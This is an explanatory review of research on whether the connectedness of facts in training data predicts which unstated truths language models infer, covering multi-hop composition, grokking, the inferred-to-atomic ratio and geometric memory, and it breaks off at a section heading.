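# Does the interconnectedness of facts in training data predict which untrained truths language models infer?

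## What the question means and how links between facts are measured

Large language models learn from text that omits many truths and contains many falsehoods. On *The Ezra Klein Show* in April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a model might overcome both problems because "all the true things are connected in the world", while lies are "kind of disconnected". In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Queloz (2025) explains the hope behind this remark. If truths support one another, a model could in principle infer missing truths from those in its training text, and detect errors because they fit poorly with the rest.

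Queloz borrows an illustration from another philosopher, Nicholas Rescher. Take a three-by-three grid, as in noughts and crosses, with a single x in the left-hand square of the middle row. Rescher lists seven truths about it:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
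7. It is not in the square where the third column meets the second row.

If the fifth truth is deleted, it can still be inferred from the others. Truths 2 and 3 place the x in the second row, which meets the third column in one square. Truth 7 rules out that square, so the x is not in the third column. The fourth truth can also be inferred if it is deleted, because the second row meets the second column in the centre, which truth 6 rules out because it lies on a diagonal. Few real subjects have facts this closely connected. A person's birthday, for instance, seldom follows from other recorded facts.

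The grid supports the claim that some truths follow from others. Amodei's hope also depends on a claim about training, that a program trained on some truths will come to state the ones that follow from them. A program could store six of Rescher's sentences and never produce the seventh. Queloz distinguishes the two claims. He thinks present models probably exploit the connections between truths only to a limited extent, and he doubts that truths about values are connected in this way at all. He also points out that connections can spread mistakes, citing a principle of the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. If P and Q are both true, then "P or not Q" is true. Someone who accepts that statement but wrongly rejects P must also reject Q, whatever Q is.

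### How a model acquires facts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Queloz gives an example in which GPT-3.5, given "the best type of pet is a", assigned probabilities of 59.49% to "dog", 18.74% to "cat" and 0.72% to "horse". Models are trained on this task, called next-token prediction. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. This training doesn't directly reward consistency, but a continuation that agrees with the earlier text is often more likely, so a model may become somewhat sensitive to consistency.

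Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast and varied body of text. This takes weeks or months and involves billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, selected set of texts. Researchers can pretrain a small model from scratch to control every fact in its training data, or fine-tune a large model that has already learned a great deal to teach it a few invented facts.

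A trained model can reach a conclusion with or without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may answer with a chain of thought, writing that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year. If it is told to answer immediately, it has to find the answer by latent reasoning, within its own computation. The difference is large in practice because a written step becomes part of the text the model works from, so once it has written "1989", it only has to recall who won the prize that year.

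The question about Swift contains neither fact, so the model has to recall both from training. Out-of-context reasoning is drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt (the text the user supplies). Evans uses the term only when the model also does not write out the intermediate steps.

### Six facts and what follows from them

A knowledge graph is a set of facts drawn as a network, with things as points and relations as labelled links between them. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, define it formally as a set of entities, a set of relation types and a set of triples, each made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Here is a small one:

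1. Ann's employer is Orbis.
2. Ben's employer is Orbis.
3. Orbis is based in Oslo.
4. Orbis's founder is Dana.
5. Oslo's country is Norway.
6. Ann lives in Oslo.

Each line is an atomic fact, meaning it states a single link. Suppose a model trains on these six sentences and nothing else about these people. It could then infer several other truths, which differ a good deal in what the model must do to infer them.

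"Where is Ann's employer based?" is a two-hop question, since the answer needs facts 1 and 3 chained together. Orbis, which the question does not name, is the bridge entity. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, write the rule for such chains as

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h is the head entity (Ann), b the bridge (Orbis), t the tail (Oslo), and r₁ and r₂ the two relations. The result, "Ann's employer is based in Oslo", is an inferred fact: it follows from atomic facts by a rule. The two facts need not come from the same stage of training. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, report that models fine-tuned on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer "Japanese" when asked what language the people in John Doe's city speak. The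 models knew about Tokyo beforehand.

Reversal is an inference from a single fact. For example, anyone who knows that Orbis's founder is Dana can say which company Dana founded. Although this takes almost no logical reasoning, a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when asked about B. This is called a reversal failure.

Facts 3 and 5 imply that Orbis is based in Norway, given the rule that a company based in a city is also based in that city's country. This inference completes a missing link by adding a direct connection between Orbis and Norway, of a kind the graph already contains. The model also needs the rule, which it could learn from training text that gives both the city and the country of other companies.

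The six facts don't settle where Ben lives. But suppose the training text also covers several hundred other employees, and nearly all of them, like Ann, live in the city where their employer is based. Then Ben probably lives in Oslo. This conclusion rests on a pattern across many examples, and it may be false. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues study this type of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They call it inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers something hidden from evidence scattered across its training documents.

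To find out which of these steps a model takes, researchers withhold some true statements, called held-out facts, from the training data and ask the model about them afterwards. A wrong answer means little if the model never learned the underlying facts. For two-hop questions, a useful measure is therefore latent composability, the share of questions the model answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps, counting only those for which it has learned both underlying facts. If a model has learned both facts for 200 questions and answers 50 of them correctly without written steps, its latent composability is 25%.

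### What "interconnected" can mean

The simplest measure is degree, the number of links an entity has. In the graph above, Orbis has degree four, Oslo three, Ann two, and Ben, Dana and Norway one each. Abramov and colleagues use a related average, the branching factor, which is the number of atomic facts divided by the number of entities. For this graph, it is six divided by six, or 1. Both measures depend only on the facts, not on how the training text presents them.

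The inferred-to-atomic ratio, written φ, does depend on the text. It is the number of inferred facts in the training data divided by the number of atomic facts they are built from. The six facts support six two-hop chains: Ann and Ben each connect through Orbis to Oslo and to Dana, Orbis connects through Oslo to Norway, and Ann connects through her home city to Norway. A text that lists only the atomic facts has φ = 0. Adding three of the chains as their own sentences, such as "Ann's employer is based in Oslo", raises φ to 3/6, or 0.5, without changing any entity's degree.

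Experimenters use the same method on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues built random graphs in which every entity is the subject of exactly 20 links, and varied how many inferred facts, which combine these links, went into the training text. A graph with 2,000 entities has 40,000 links, or atomic facts. They left 5% of these out of all inferred facts, so 38,000 were available to combine. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses two graphs of equal size in the same training run, but includes inferred facts from only one.

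| Data set | Atomic facts | Possible two-hop chains | Chains stated in training | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's graph, atomic facts only | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's graph, three chains added | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| *Latent Fact Composition*, one graph | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| *Latent Fact Composition*, the other graph | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, lower ratio | 38,000 | about 720,000 | about 274,000 | 7.2 |
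| Wang and colleagues, higher ratio | 38,000 | about 720,000 | about 684,000 | 18 |

Within each pair the facts are equally linked, and only the number of consequences spelled out in the text differs. (The text also gets longer as φ rises, which an experimenter has to allow for.)

Degree limits the ratio of two-hop facts to atomic facts, since a text can state only the chains that exist. Abramov and colleagues show that in a large random graph with branching factor b, this ratio cannot go much above b. The arrangement of the links matters too, at least in small graphs. Their worked example has four entities, three atomic facts and two two-hop facts, a ratio of 2/3. Adding two entities and two well-placed links gives six two-hop facts and five atomic facts, a ratio of 6/5, while the branching factor rises only from 0.75 to 0.83. The ratio can be low in real data. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set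 of questions built from Wikipedia, they put it at about 0.5.

A ratio doesn't show who the combined statements are about. The three chains added to Ann's graph could all begin with Ann, and Ben would then appear in the training text only in the single sentence about his employer. Compositional exposure is whether a given fact or entity appeared in training as part of a combined, multi-step statement. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) uses 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, one friend and one enemy, divided into two populations. The training text contained combined statements about people in one population, and only separate facts about people in the other. The paper also varies the form of exposure, by either naming the bridge in a combined statement ("Ann's employer, Orbis, is based in Oslo") or leaving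 it out. Many papers draw the same contrast by calling a test question in-distribution if its atomic facts appeared in other combinations during training, and out-of-distribution if they appeared only singly.

Co-occurrence, a cruder measure, means that two entities appear in the same training document, whether or not any sentence connects them. A staff newsletter might mention Ann in one paragraph and an Oslo office in the next. A model trained on it may associate Ann with Oslo and so give the right city for her employer without using the link through Orbis. This is a persistent concern in tests of large models on real facts, and Karmim and colleagues object that earlier work of that kind does not control for it. A graph can also be densely linked even when every fact appears in a separate document.

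The final property is the variety of contexts in which a fact appears. "Ann's employer is Orbis" might occur a hundred times in the same words, or once each in a news item, a tax form and a wedding speech. *Facts in Stats* (2025) controlled this diversity experimentally and found that low diversity impairs generalization beyond the kind of data a model trained on. Variety may matter even for plain recall. Karmim and colleagues gave each invented person five paraphrased biographies, with the attributes in shuffled order, because earlier experiments had shown that models could not otherwise retrieve single facts reliably.

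### What would count as prediction

*Beyond Scaling* (2025) predicts how well a model will recall stated facts using SMI, a measure computed before training from the content of the data and the size of the model. Across models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, SMI had a strong linear relation to later accuracy on factual questions, accounting for more than 84% of the variation (R² > 0.84). The corresponding test for inference would take held-out facts whose component facts the model knows, score them beforehand by degree, exposure or some other measure of the training data, and check whether the model gets the high-scoring facts right more often than the low-scoring ones.

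A single φ for a whole data set might predict that one model will infer more than another, but not whether a given model will do better on facts about Ann or about Ben. Abramov and colleagues get a little closer by computing the ratio separately for each relation. Degree and compositional exposure are measured for individual entities, so they can in principle distinguish one held-out fact from another.

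A measure of connection also has to predict what models infer better than repetition does. In ordinary text, a famous company has many links, appears in many documents and is described in many ways, so the measures rise together, along with frequency. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the answers of nanochat, a small open model, with its pretraining text, and finds accuracy more than twice as high on questions whose answers are frequent there as on questions whose answers are rare. If well-connected facts are just the ones repeated often, their connections explain nothing more. Memorization is also hard to rule out. Evans concedes that often nobody knows for sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it, and he picks examples like the Swift question because they are unlikely to appear in training text. An experimenter who invents the facts can make sure that the examples don't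 appear there.

A competing predictor comes from the model itself. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which support generalization beyond their own recall, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but cannot build on in a given task. In the experiments, models learned new labels for some subjects and were then asked for the labels of others. Each label depended on an older fact about the subject, but this link was not stated. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success depended strongly on whether a simple linear classifier could identify the older fact from the model's internal states before fine-tuning. This predicted success better than the model's ability to recall the fact. However, the measurement is taken after pretraining and doesn't show which property of the training text, if any, makes a fact active.

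## Models trained from scratch: how many stated consequences are needed

The inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, comes from an experiment that used only invented facts. Wang and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to chain two facts without writing out the first step. Large models often failed at this, but the cause was unclear because nobody had controlled their training data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on their random graph of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 atomic facts.

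The model used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with eight layers, each working on the output of the one before. It was trained on all 40,000 atomic facts and a random portion of the two-hop facts that follow from 38,000 of them. The other 2,000 atomic facts were not used in any two-hop fact in the training text. The test used two-hop facts held out of training. Each entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop fact was four tokens long, made up of the head, two relations and the tail, which the model had to supply.

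### A late rise in accuracy

At φ = 7.2, the model took about 14,000 training steps to fit its training text, meaning that it reproduced over 99% of the atomic and inferred facts in it. Until then, its best score on held-out two-hop facts was 9.2%. With further training, its score rose close to 100%, after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call improvement this long after a model has fitted its training data grokking. Someone who stopped training at 14,000 steps would have concluded that the model had memorized its text and learned no rule. Each step used 512 examples, so the model had gone through the text about 23 times when it first fitted it, and more than 1,100 times by the end.

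A higher φ made the rise come sooner. At φ = 18, the model answered 96.7% of the held-out questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training text. But it had less left to infer, because at that ratio the text includes about 95% of all the chains that the 38,000 facts allow, compared with about 38% at φ = 7.2.

Raising φ also lengthens the text, which could be the real cause. To check, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9.0 and varied the number of entities, so that the text grew but its mixture stayed the same. The number of passes through the data between learning the stated facts and getting the held-out ones right hardly changed. This suggests that grokking needs a critical mixture of data, not a critical amount as earlier work had proposed. Larger models took fewer steps but otherwise behaved similarly. Giving entities two-token names, with parts shared between them, delayed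 the rise in accuracy on held-out facts but didn't prevent it.

The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to chain facts, but the training text has to state a large share of the consequences before the model infers the rest. That is a demanding condition for anyone who hopes that a model will fill in missing truths by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether well-connected facts are easier to build on, because every entity has 20 outgoing links whatever the value of φ.

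Even then, after 2 million training steps, the model answered none of the questions that required chaining two of the 2,000 facts it had seen only individually. It failed because it had not stored these facts where the second step of a chain could retrieve them.

### The storage argument

Wang and colleagues used two methods to see what changed during the long training. The logit lens treats a layer's intermediate state as if it were the final output, to show which token it is closest to. Causal tracing replaces one intermediate state with the corresponding state from a different question and checks whether the answer changes. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the bridge entity, and the upper layers used it to look up the second. The bridge entity was already present at the start of grokking, but the answer barely depended on it. The model had apparently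 first memorized each stated chain as a separate item, and only later switched to combining facts.

They explain the switch by the fact that combining takes less storage. If A atomic facts are available for chaining, a model that memorizes has to store those facts and all φA stated chains, for a total of A + φA items. A model that combines has to store the atomic facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of each fact that serves as a second step, for a total of at most 2A items. With A = 38,000, the counts are as follows.

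| φ | Chains stated | Items to memorize | Most items needed to combine | Memorizing ÷ combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,000 | 57,000 | 57,000 | 1.0 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 174,800 | 76,000 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |

(In the first row, 19,000 chains can use at most 19,000 different facts as second steps, so the upper layers need no more copies than that.)

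Training favours the smaller store partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters and so penalizes solutions that rely on many large ones. If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier, and it did when Wang and colleagues tested this at φ = 9.0. The explanation also accounts for the result with more entities, because doubling A doubles both stores and leaves their ratio unchanged.

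The count gives the direction of the effect but no threshold. On these figures, combining is certain to be more efficient once φ passes 1, but the argument doesn't determine how much more efficient it must be before a model switches. Later papers nevertheless treat the results as showing a threshold, and they disagree on its value. Abramov and colleagues put the minimum at around 3.6, with slow learning, while *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts it at about 5.4. The original paper describes an effect on speed, so a model that fails at a low φ may not have trained for long enough.

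### Comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on comparisons, which allow both lookups at once, whereas in a two-hop chain one lookup has to finish before the other can start. The data described 1,000 entities, each with one of 20 ordered values for each of 20 attributes, such as age. For age, the inferred facts stated which of two entities was younger, or that they were the same age. This time, a tenth of the atomic facts never appeared in an inferred fact.

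At φ = 7.2 accuracy rose late, as before, but the model now also compared entities correctly using facts it had seen only on their own, not in comparisons. Causal tracing suggests that this worked because the model retrieved both values in its lower layers and compared them in its upper ones, so it needed only one copy of each fact. The same ratio can therefore have different effects depending on the rule, since stating consequences of some facts taught the model to draw consequences of others for comparisons but not for chains.

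A harder version of this task comes closest to the idea of truths that support one another. The researchers left a tenth of the attribute values out of the training text and included only some comparisons with entities whose values the text did give. For example, the text might not give Ben's age but say that he is older than someone aged 40 and younger than someone aged 42, which implies that he is 41. On average, the text included more than 50 such comparisons for each entity with a missing value.

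In the test, the model compared two entities whose values were both missing, and it got 99.3% right. When the researchers asked it for the missing values directly, it gave most of them correctly, though it had never trained on that task. They also gave the same kind of problem to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading commercial models at the time, with the facts in the prompt. The best result was 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

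So a model can recover an unstated fact from many stated ones that together determine it. But the training text contained 563,000 statements, and the researchers tried only one density of comparisons. It is still unknown how many links to an unstated fact the text must contain before a model can recover it.

### Completing missing links

Completing a missing link asks more of a model than joining two relations together, because it must also work out which named relation the chain corresponds to. A father's father, for example, is a grandfather. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, study this task. (The first author is Xinyi Wang. Boshi Wang led the work on grokking.)

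They generated graphs from hidden rules of two to four steps. One such rule is that if a place neighbours a second place, and the second is in some region, then the first is in that region too. New entities were more likely to link to entities that already had many links, which produced a few heavily connected hubs, as in real knowledge graphs. They trained the models on single links, some of which followed from others by the rules. They then tested the models on 1,000 further links that also followed, with ten options for each.

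The nearest equivalent of φ here is the deducible ratio, the number of training links that follow from a rule divided by the number that don't. Raising it improved accuracy at first, evidently because examples of a rule help a model learn it, but then made little difference. The researchers tested no ratio above 0.9. Even 0.9 is far lower than 7.2, but the two ratios are hard to compare because choosing among ten options is easier than naming one entity out of 2,000.

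Increasing the number of relations in the graph from 10 to 100 raised accuracy, perhaps because misleading coincidences became rarer. Adding entities mostly lowered accuracy when the graph had only 10 relations and five rules.

In one of these experiments, the researchers increased density by raising the number of links from 10,000 to 100,000 while keeping the number of entities at 10,000, so the branching factor rose from 1 to 10. Accuracy improved, but the denser graph also contained many more instances of each rule, and either change could explain the gain. In the runs with more entities, the number of links grew in proportion and the branching factor stayed at 10, yet accuracy generally fell. Density alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model infers unstated facts.

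Wang, Tan and colleagues then combine these properties into one measure, graph search entropy:

H(G) = Nₑ × (log λ + Hʳ(G)).

The terms in the brackets measure uncertainty in a walk from entity to entity along the graph's links, with the route chosen to be as unpredictable as possible. The first term, log λ, is the average uncertainty at each step about which entity comes next. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table that records which entities link to which. The second term is the uncertainty about which relation the walk will follow. Nₑ is the number of entities.

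For example, every entity in the random graph from the grokking experiments has 20 outgoing links with 20 different relations, so each step is a choice among 20, and λ is 20. With base-2 logarithms, each term is about 4.3 bits, and the total for 2,000 entities is about 17,300 bits. If every entity had 40 such links, each term would grow by one bit and the total would reach about 21,300 bits.

This entropy predicts how large a model has to be. For each graph, Wang, Tan and colleagues found the smallest model that performed as well as any on unseen links. Entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in that size (R² = 0.85), and each additional bit corresponded to about 124 more parameters, or about 0.008 bits of reasoning per parameter. An earlier estimate for plain storage of facts was 250 times as high, at 2 bits per parameter, although they note that the two calculations measure different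 kinds of information. They also tested the formula on FB15K-237, a set of 310,116 real facts from Google's Freebase database, and it predicted a size very close to the one they observed.

On this account, a more intricate graph needs a model with more parameters. But a single entropy value, like a single φ, cannot distinguish one missing link from another, so it cannot predict which ones a model will infer.

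### Longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how many stated examples models need to learn to take three or four steps rather than two. They trained small GPT-2 models on the facts about 500 invented people together with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". They arranged the people in five tiers of 100 and gave each person 20 relations, each leading to someone in the tier above. All questions started from the bottom tier. They counted a task as learned when a model answered more than 80% of unseen questions correctly.

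| Steps in the chain | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set | Share of possible questions | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | about 33 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 250 |

The last column divides the number of training questions by the number of atomic facts they draw on, which is 4,000 for two steps, 6,000 for three and 8,000 for four. The researchers tried no smaller set for two steps, so that row may overstate how many questions are needed. With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three steps and 6.3% for four. As chains get longer, a model must see a smaller share of the possible questions, but the number it must see grows tenfold with each added step. In a smaller world, with 250 people and ten relations, that number grew fivefold from two steps to three and fourfold from three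 to four.

Longer chains involve more facts and many more combinations of relations. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues kept the chains at four steps but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The model could then learn the task from 20,000 questions instead of 2 million, so most of the difficulty came from the number of combinations.

Models needed 100,000 four-step questions, a twentieth of the original number, when they learned two-step and then three-step questions first. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less. Longer chains also required more layers, because the models looked up the bridge entities one after another.

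A model needs far more training to infer a truth four links away from the stated facts than one two links away if it doesn't write out the steps, even though both truths are equally certain. The training needed grew in the same way for larger versions of GPT-2 and for one that had already trained on ordinary text. These results count against the simple view that a model will infer whatever follows from the facts it is trained on.

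### Raising the ratio for real facts

The facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA have a ratio φ of about 0.5, which puts them at the top of the storage table, where combining facts saves almost no storage. Abramov and colleagues tried to raise the ratio by taking small samples from the data set and having a language model write more facts and questions in the same style. For comparisons, mostly about whether two places are in the same country, they went from 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 atomic and 8,000 inferred (φ = 8). For two- and three-step chains, they went from 200 atomic and 100 inferred facts to 800 atomic and 5,000 inferred (φ = 6.25).

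An eight-layer model trained from scratch on the enlarged comparison set answered 96% of questions correctly when the facts had never appeared in a training question. Without the additions, it scored 59%, not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. On chaining questions, the model trained on the enlarged set scored 93% on new combinations of facts it had already practised combining, but only 7% on facts it had seen only on their own. Comparing and chaining differed in the same way in the artificial worlds. Results were weaker when the facts appeared within full Wikipedia paragraphs.

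The success with comparisons may not be due to the ratio alone, because the number of statements also grew fifty-fold and the graph gained new entities and links. Some of the additions were false, which Abramov and colleagues consider harmless or even helpful for learning the pattern. A model that learns from false examples how to combine facts may be better at inference, but it has also been trained on errors, and the paper leaves the effect on its factual accuracy to future work.

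Density matters indirectly, because a sparse graph has few consequences to state. If Orbis took on one more employee, the number of chains through it would rise from four to six. To get more consequences without inventing facts, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* selects a densely linked portion of Wikidata5M, a large graph of real facts. This portion is unusually well connected. Selecting it also raises density and φ together, so a comparison with sparser data could not show which one caused a difference in results.

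### Whether the long training is needed

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption, implicit in discussions of thresholds, that grokking is worth aiming for. They rebuilt the world of 2,000 entities with φ = 18 and trained transformers that run their input through the same layers repeatedly. Unlike the standard design, these models can eventually chain facts that they have seen only separately. The models fit the training text after about 100,000 steps but took about a million to become reliable on such chains.

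The researchers then added training examples in which each of these facts appeared in a chain with an ordinary fact, both as a first step and as a second. The models now reached the same ability within 300,000 steps, by the same internal route through the bridge entity. He and colleagues conclude that grokking is the extension of an existing route to more facts, rather than the sudden discovery of a way to reason. The route forms early for facts that the text often combines, and long training gradually brings in the remaining facts, which happens faster when the text contains enough examples of them in combination.

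When they added only the chains with these facts as the second step, test accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the models no longer reached the correct answers through the bridge. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to chain. After further training on 2,000 new facts, even models that had learned to chain could use a new fact straight away only as the first step of a chain, not as the second.

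He and colleagues tested only models with shared layers, so their findings may not carry over to ordinary models. If they do, stated consequences and extra training can partly replace each other. A prediction based on φ would then also have to account for how long the model trained.

### Structure from single links

All the experiments so far suggest that a model needs to see consequences stated. Work on what researchers call geometric memory complicates this. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways in which a model could store the same links. Each entity u has an embedding Φ(u), a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In associative memory the embeddings are arbitrary, and a separate table W records which entities go together. The score for v as the continuation of u is

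Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The simplest form of geometric memory has no such table. The score is Φ(u) · Φ(v), which is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions, so the facts are stored in how the entities are arranged. This arrangement is like a map drawn from a list of neighbouring towns. The map also shows which other towns are close together, though the list never mentions those pairs.

The main test used a star-shaped graph, with thousands of separate arms of equal length extending from a central node. The models learned every link individually, in both directions. For three-quarters of the arms, they also learned to name the node next to the centre when given the node at the tip. When tested on the remaining arms, they reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. Following the links one by one would have taken up to ten lookups, and the models were not trained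 to work through the steps in between.

There was less than one stated consequence per arm, and every arm has several links, so φ was below 0.2, far less than the 250 that four-step chains needed in the study by Yao and colleagues. The difference between the tasks probably explains the gap. The star has only one kind of link and one question to learn, while the invented people had 20 relations that could combine in 160,000 ways over four steps. Yao and colleagues also found that the requirement fell sharply when they removed most of those combinations.

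The arrangement appeared even when the model trained only on single links (φ = 0). The embeddings of an arm's tip and its first node were already closer to each other than to those of other arms. The model still needed some examples of the question before it could use this arrangement, but it could then answer for arms that the examples had not covered. A model can apparently learn about distant connections from a text that states none of them.

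This also challenges the storage argument. A star has about as many links as nodes, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a lookup table for it takes up at most twice the space of the geometric version, and sometimes the same. The geometry wasn't easier to learn either, since models trained on tiny graphs learned the lookup table within two training steps but took about 100 to develop the geometry. In sufficiently wide models, the geometry emerged even without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace it to a tendency of very simple networks to learn the broadest patterns in a table of links first, but they say they cannot explain why larger networks favor it. Both accounts can be true. Saving space may lead a model to stop memorizing stated chains, but something else must produce the geometry when the training data states no chains.

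*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that freezing the embeddings at random values made accuracy on multi-step questions collapse in nearly every setting, even when the model wrote out its steps. This is evidence that the arrangement of the embeddings matters.

A weakness of such a map is that closeness doesn't show how two things are related. If Ann and Oslo end up near each other, she might live there, work for a company based there, or have only a loose connection with the city. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that geometric storage may lead a model to invent associations. They also list as an open question which features of a graph, such as its degree or connectivity, make the geometry more likely to form. This is close to asking whether interconnected facts lead to better inference, which their experiments on abstract symbols don't answer.

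### From artificial graphs to ordinary text

Researchers' control over which chains are stated makes these experiments informative, but it also makes the training data unlike ordinary text. When researchers sample chains at random, the missing chains closely resemble the stated ones. Writers, however, choose what to spell out. Many texts mention the country where a famous company is based, and perhaps none gives the home city of its founder's accountant, so the unstated consequences in real text tend to involve people and places that appear rarely in a model's training data. The 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA describes a set of questions and their supporting facts. It is weak evidence of the ratio in a model's full pretraining text, where someone would first have to decide which sentences count as atomic.

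Another difference is that most of the artificial entities are arbitrary symbols, while a name like "Bank of Norway" indicates its country. Wang, Tan and colleagues found that when they rewrote the Freebase facts as English sentences, the relation between model size and accuracy became much noisier. They expect that a smaller model would suffice if names were meaningful, and they caution that their results don't apply directly to pretraining on large bodies of text. Also, few models will train on the same document 1,100 times.

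The largest gap between these experiments and real data is in how facts are connected. In the random graphs that produced φ, the atomic facts are independent of one another. Where Orbis is based has no bearing on who founded it or where its staff live, so if the text omits the location, a model can infer it only from a stated chain that passes through it. Real facts loosely constrain many other facts. An employee's commute, accent and tax office all suggest a city without proving it. Experiments with exact rules cannot measure how well a model weighs such evidence. They also cannot test whether a model would detect a false statement, because a false fact would fit the rest of a random graph as well as a true one.

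## Models trained from scratch: which facts must be seen in combination

In the grokking experiment, the 2,000 facts the model failed on were about entities as well connected as any others in the graph. The only difference was that these facts had never appeared in a combined statement.

Ann's graph shows how a text can contain many links and still leave a fact unusable for some inferences. Suppose a text lists the six atomic facts and adds three combined statements: the founder of Ann's employer is Dana, the founder of Ben's employer is Dana, and the country of Ann's home city is Norway. Then φ is 0.5, and Orbis has more links than anything else in the graph, but none of the combined statements uses the fact that Orbis is based in Oslo. If the experiments below are a guide, a model trained on a large text of this kind could reproduce that fact and still fail to infer where Ann's employer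 is based. It might still infer which country Orbis is based in. The Oslo fact is the second step in locating Ann's employer but the first step in finding Orbis's country, and a fact's position matters a great deal in these experiments.

### People who appear only in single facts

Karmim and colleagues invented two groups of people and gave everyone the same number of attributes and relationships, so the groups were equally well connected. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on biographies of everyone and on statements that combined facts about one group. These combined statements usually made up 70% of the training mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the group with combined statements, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other group, whose facts had appeared only one at a time.

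Without any combined statements in its training text, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better. The researchers tried nine additions to the training text, written in prose or as structured records. Some of these contained combined statements that named the bridge entity, combined statements that left it out, or both.

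| Added to the training text | Two-hop accuracy, group with combined statements | Two-hop accuracy, group with single facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| Prose, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Prose, bridge left out | 54% | 1% |
| Prose, both versions | 68% | 1% |
| Records, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Records, bridge left out | 71% | 1% |
| Records, both versions | 69% | 1% |
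| Prose and records, both versions | 76% | 1% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

Statements that named the bridge were useless by themselves, probably because they made the task too easy. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", a model only has to recall where Delia Crane was born to predict "Ashford". It never has to work out who Marcus's friend is without seeing the name, as it must in the test. Adding these statements to prose that left the bridge out raised accuracy from 54% to 68%. But in a repeat with a model built like Meta's Llama, the same addition lowered accuracy from 69% to 58%, so it is doubtful that naming the bridge helps at all.

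The 76% may overstate how well the model inferred new facts. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't report keeping the same combined facts out of the pretraining text, so some of the answers may have been in that text. One of their results also suggests this. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 60% of the questions for which it had learned both single facts, which is lower than its overall score. A model that relied on chaining should do better when it has learned both facts.

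This problem doesn't affect the main result, the failure on the other group. Forgetting doesn't explain that failure either, because two-hop accuracy was only 1% or 2% even in conditions where recall of single facts in this group stayed between 75% and 97%. In other conditions, some of the additions crowded out the biographies, and recall fell as low as 37%. Accuracy on three-step questions never exceeded 2%, and it didn't improve even for people in the group with combined statements.

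Karmim and colleagues conclude that chaining requires exposure to combined statements in pretraining. Their design allows a clean comparison, but it can't show what kind of exposure a fact needs. Every friend and enemy belonged to the person's own group, so the people with only single facts never appeared in a combined statement as subject, bridge or answer. The paper also leaves open whether this holds for ordinary text. Long documents often mention related facts close together, which might partly substitute for combined statements.

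### The second step

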